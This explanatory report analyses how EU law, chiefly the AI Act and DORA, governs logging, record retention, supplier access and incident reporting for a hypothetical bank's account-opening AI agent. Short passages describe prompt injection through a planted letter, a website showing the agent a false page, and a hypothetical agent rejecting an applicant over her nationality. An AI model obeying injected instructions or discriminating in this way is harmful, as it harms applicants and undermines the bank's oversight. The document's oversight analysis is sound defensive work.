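*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists required log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. There is no such list for the bank's agent. A face check at the document vendor also falls outside this category if its only purpose is to confirm that the applicant is the person in the passport.

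The bank therefore has to work out for itself which events matter. A log of times and success codes would be cheap but wouldn't show why the agent rejected someone. Tool arguments, replies and the model's stated reasons would be more useful.

Substantial changes are harder to log. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. An unannounced change of model might qualify. Since the bank couldn't detect this from the model's name, it should also log the results of its daily test applications.

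*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. Whether a company can comply therefore depends on how much drift it must be able to trace, since daily tests can miss small changes. The paper also argues that a system provider should begin with a complete inventory of its agent's external actions. The bank could write that inventory in an afternoon because its agent has only three tools. A coding agent that can run any program would be much harder to inventory.

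### Logs under a party's control

System providers must keep the logs under Article 19, and deployers under Article 26. Both must keep them for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

Six months of the bank's new text would need about 440 gigabytes, so storage is a minor obstacle. But six months may be too short to catch rare faults. If one run in 10,000 is bad and the bank inspects 1% of its runs, it needs 299 days for a 95% chance of inspecting a bad one. By then, a bank that kept logs only for the six-month minimum would have deleted the first four months of them. The Act requires system providers to keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years.

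Both articles apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", the wording the European Commission's *Article 26* uses for deployers. The same limit applies when an authority asks a system provider for its logs. The Act doesn't define control. It could cover only files on the bank's own servers, or also records that the bank could get by changing a setting or using a right in a contract.

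Customers get reasoning summaries only if they request them, so on the narrow reading, a bank that never asks has no summaries to keep. Article 12 closes part of this gap by requiring the bank to build an agent that can record relevant events. The bank couldn't excuse an empty log by saying it had left logging off. But Article 12 doesn't help with records that no supplier offers.

The limit is reasonable, since nobody can keep a record they never receive. But it also lets a company reduce its duties by arranging to receive fewer records.

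| Record of one application | Who has it | Does the Act plainly require anyone to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, replies and the final recommendation | Bank | Yes, the bank, where they serve Article 12's purposes |
| Reasoning summary | Bank, if it asks for one | Yes, once it is in the bank's logs, but it is unclear whether the bank has to ask |
| Full reasoning | Model provider; the bank may have an encrypted copy | No, not in readable form |
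| Text of the web pages that the model read | Depends on the provider; Anthropic's customers get an encrypted copy | No, not in readable form |
| Changes to the servers or software running the model | Model provider | No |
| Software version, staff review and subcontractors behind a passport verdict | Document vendor | No, unless its contract with the bank requires it |

The last column covers only the AI Act's rules on high-risk logs. Makers of general-purpose models must separately document their models, but that documentation doesn't show what a model did for a particular applicant. Data protection and financial laws may also require the vendor or the credit bureau to keep some records.

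Companies can fall short of their record-keeping duties even with logs they control. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The bank could test this by asking an employee to produce the full trace of one application from five months ago.

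### What suppliers must hand over

Article 25(4) is the closest the Act comes to giving the bank access to its suppliers' records. The system provider and each supplier must make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of things suppliers provide. The term appears in the European Commission's *Article 25* but not in the older text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*. The change probably clarified the rule more than it extended it, because components were already on the list and *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats models as one kind of component.

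CERRE also points out that the Act gives little detail about what the parties have to exchange. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but using them would be voluntary. In September 2025 the office was planning separate guidance on duties along the supply chain, according to *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Article 25(4) entitles the bank to what it needs to comply, but the bank's duty to keep logs covers only those it controls. A model provider could therefore resist a request for its logs by arguing that the bank can comply without them and has no right to them.

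The bank's best reply would be to cite duties that have no such limit. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the agent can interpret its output correctly. The bank must also monitor the agent's performance and investigate serious incidents, and it could argue that it can't properly investigate a suspicious rejection without seeing the reasoning behind it. Whether a regulator or court would agree is uncertain, and a bank that buys on standard terms may have little power to insist.

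The supplier can also invoke trade secrets. The clause in Article 25 that protects them mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3, not paragraph 4, but the Act's recitals say suppliers should help without compromising their secrets. A narrow request would be harder to refuse on these grounds. The document vendor could add its software version, any staff review and its subcontractors' names to each verdict without revealing how its software works. The model provider could agree to decrypt the reasoning for a single disputed application.

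Two groups may have no obligations to the bank. Someone who publishes a free, open-source tool doesn't need an agreement with its users, although this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. If the document vendor passes images to a face-matching company, that company's contract is with the vendor, and the article doesn't make clear whether the company would also need an agreement with the bank.

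### Audit rights under DORA

EU banks already have a more specific rule on outside suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how financial firms manage their technology since January 2025, and its Article 30 lists terms that their contracts with technology suppliers must contain.

Every such contract must specify where the supplier will process and store data, and the supplier must give notice before changing the location. The supplier must also help the bank with any incident related to its service. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the bank gets the right to monitor the supplier's performance continuously and to inspect and audit it. Opening accounts may well be such a function, but the bank would have to assess that.

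These rights are stronger than any in Article 25(4). They would let the bank ask a document vendor how it records staff reviews and then check. But a right to audit doesn't guarantee a log of every run, since an auditor can only examine records the supplier has kept. DORA also lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. A model provider that serves thousands of companies from the same servers has good reason to ask for this, so the bank might receive an outside auditor's report instead of inspecting the servers itself.

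Incident reports filed under DORA show how dependent financial firms are on shared technology. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents, and about a third affected more than one country, according to Finance Magnates' *EU’s First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread*. The authorities attributed part of the wider risk to shared infrastructure and outsourced services. The article doesn't give a figure for incidents involving AI agents.

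### Monitoring and reporting incidents

Article 72 requires the system provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as the software behind the document check. But the article doesn't oblige the operators of those other systems to supply any data.

As a deployer, the bank fulfils its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. As a system provider, it still has to monitor the agent under Article 72, but it can build this into a monitoring system it already has.

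Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The system provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

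Banks report major technology failures under DORA, so they need an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). A deployer that finds a serious incident must tell the system provider "immediately", which the Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Commission published the draft for consultation in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), so a final version may differ.

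For the applicant rejected over her nationality, the 15 days start when the bank becomes aware of the incident. If the only evidence is in reasoning the bank can't read, the bank may never become aware of the incident and so never have to report it. Comparing rejection rates across nationalities might reveal a pattern, but it wouldn't show what happened in her case.

Once an investigation begins, a bank's supervisor that can't get the information it needs about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to enforce access, which the bank itself can't do. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. The article refers to information "related to the general-purpose AI model", which may not include the record of one conversation.

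The record may no longer exist when the AI Office answers. If the bank reported the incident on day 15 and the supervisor asked the AI Office the same day, the answer could arrive on day 45, after OpenAI's default retention period of up to 30 days had passed. The bank should ask the model provider to preserve any records as soon as it suspects a problem.

The bank must also tell the authorities before it alters the agent in ways that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule binds the system provider, but it doesn't stop the model provider from updating the model the next day.

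### When the rules apply

The EU's amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the duties described here. They were published on July 24, 2026, and took effect three days later.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Logging, retention and supplier agreements for uses such as credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
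| Commission guidance and a template for monitoring plans under Article 72 | Due by September 2, 2027 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | August 2, 2026, but see below |

The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 themselves. But both articles apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a credit system as high-risk take effect only in December 2027. It is unclear what, if anything, the two articles require of the bank before then.

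The bank's agent might be exempt even after that date. If a high-risk system is already in service when the Act's rules begin to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly, which a recital treats as equivalent to a substantial modification. The bank will probably have to replace the model eventually, because providers retire old ones, and that could bring the agent under the Act. If the provider changes the model without telling the bank, the agent could become subject to the Act without the bank knowing. The text doesn't clearly settle whether such a change would count as a change to the agent's design.

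### A shared trace format

Companies could also share more than the law requires. This is difficult partly because each company records the same events under different names.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these events common names. They cover token counts and tool calls, and they have separate fields for the model a customer requested and the model that answered. A bank that fills in both fields can search for every request that a substitute model handled. In 2025, OpenTelemetry still labelled the conventions as in development, so field names could change and break a monitor that relied on them.

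The conventions advise software makers to leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs unless the customer chooses to record them. This default protects applicants but removes most of what a monitor needs. Under it, the bank's trace might show that the agent called the credit bureau, waited 0.8 seconds and then used 1,900 tokens, but it wouldn't show why the agent rejected the applicant.

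The bank can keep sensitive text, such as credit files, in a separate store with stricter access and put only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer investigating a delay would then see the timings without the text, while a fraud investigator could open the text.

A shared format immediately improves the bank's view of its own systems, but the bank can see into the vendor's systems only if the vendor agrees to send records. The vendor might object that a detailed trace would expose its internal design or its other suppliers' trade secrets. It could instead send a single span covering the whole check, labelled with the bank's trace identifier and the software version. That would answer most of the bank's questions and let the bank match each check to its own records.

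### Exports of audit logs

Some model providers let business customers download audit logs, a term used for two different kinds of record. An administrative log shows who created a key, changed a setting or gave a colleague access, while a content export contains the conversations. OpenAI's audit log for its developer platform is an administrative log, which lists users' actions and changes to an organisation's configuration.

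The provider's administrative log could help the bank explain a sudden gap in its own records. If an employee switched off approvals for calls to the document vendor, the harness log would show only that the approvals had stopped, while the provider's log might include the employee's name and the time of the change. The provider's log couldn't help with the rejected applicant's case, because no setting changed.

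Exports can also leave out whole features. In early 2026, Anthropic warned business customers that its audit logs and compliance exports did not capture activity in Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. A company that bought the exports to meet its record-keeping duties could have assumed they covered all its staff's use of Claude. To find such gaps, the bank could ask an employee to perform one known action in every feature it uses, wait a day and look for each action in the export. It would need to repeat the test whenever the provider added a feature.

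Content exports raise the strongest privacy objection because they can turn a security tool into a way of watching employees. They also put a large amount of sensitive text in one place. The bank can limit who opens the exports and record each time someone does, but it can't remove the risk entirely while it has to keep the logs for six months. If its harness already records the same conversations, a second full copy adds risk for little benefit.

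### Identifiers for agents

Audit logs mostly help the deployer, while agent identifiers would mainly help the companies whose tools the agent uses. If each agent had its own identifier instead of sharing the bank's key, the credit bureau could block a faulty agent without cutting off the whole bank, and could tell the bank which agent to investigate.

An identifier that is only a name would be easy to fake. A more secure design gives the agent's harness a private key to sign each request, and the bureau checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the private key, but not that the agent is working properly or still runs on the model the bank tested. For example, an attacker who plants instructions in a letter could make the real agent send a harmful request with a valid signature.

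Permanent identifiers could let tool operators follow an agent from one task to another and learn about the people it serves. The bank could reduce this risk by using a stable identifier for the agent and a new random one for each application. Only the bank could connect the random identifier to an applicant. This would do little to protect her from the credit bureau, which needs her name, but it would help with tools that don't need it.

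Identification can also make an agent easier to attack. A website that recognised the bank's agent could show it a false page about an employer and show everyone else the real one. The bank might therefore identify its agent to the bureau and the document vendor but not to every site the agent reads. Requests to those sites come from the model provider's or search service's servers, so the bank may have no way to identify itself to them anyway.

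### Evaluators inside the laboratories

None of these methods would show an outsider the model's hidden reasoning or the provider's changes to its servers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories, and he committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

The evaluators would gain this access, and the bank would learn only what they were allowed to publish. They could still check things that no customer can, such as whether a provider ever serves a cheaper model at busy times, whether its count of reasoning tokens is accurate, and whether its summaries leave out important parts of the reasoning.

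Suppose evaluators compared 1,000 summaries with the original reasoning and found no serious omissions. They could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all summaries had one. If every one of the bank's 300,000 daily steps had a summary, up to about 900 a day could still omit something important. The bank would know how far to trust summaries in general, but not whether the rejected applicant's summary was one of those with an omission.

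The laboratories have good reasons to limit this access. Customers' conversations are private, and an evaluator who could copy model weights or training methods would be a serious security risk. Evaluators could do much of the work on the laboratory's machines without taking copies away, using test conversations or conversations from customers who had agreed. Checks on how the provider serves the model to real customers would need more access, because a provider could handle test requests differently.

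Independence is harder to arrange, because evaluators who rely on a laboratory for pay, access and permission to publish may hesitate to report bad news. Outside funding and a guaranteed right to publish would help, as would a rule that the laboratory can't dismiss them for what they find. The commitments were also voluntary, so a company can withdraw the access it grants. An evaluator's report would be more useful to the bank if the bank's contract required the model provider to keep allowing the evaluations and to send the bank the results.
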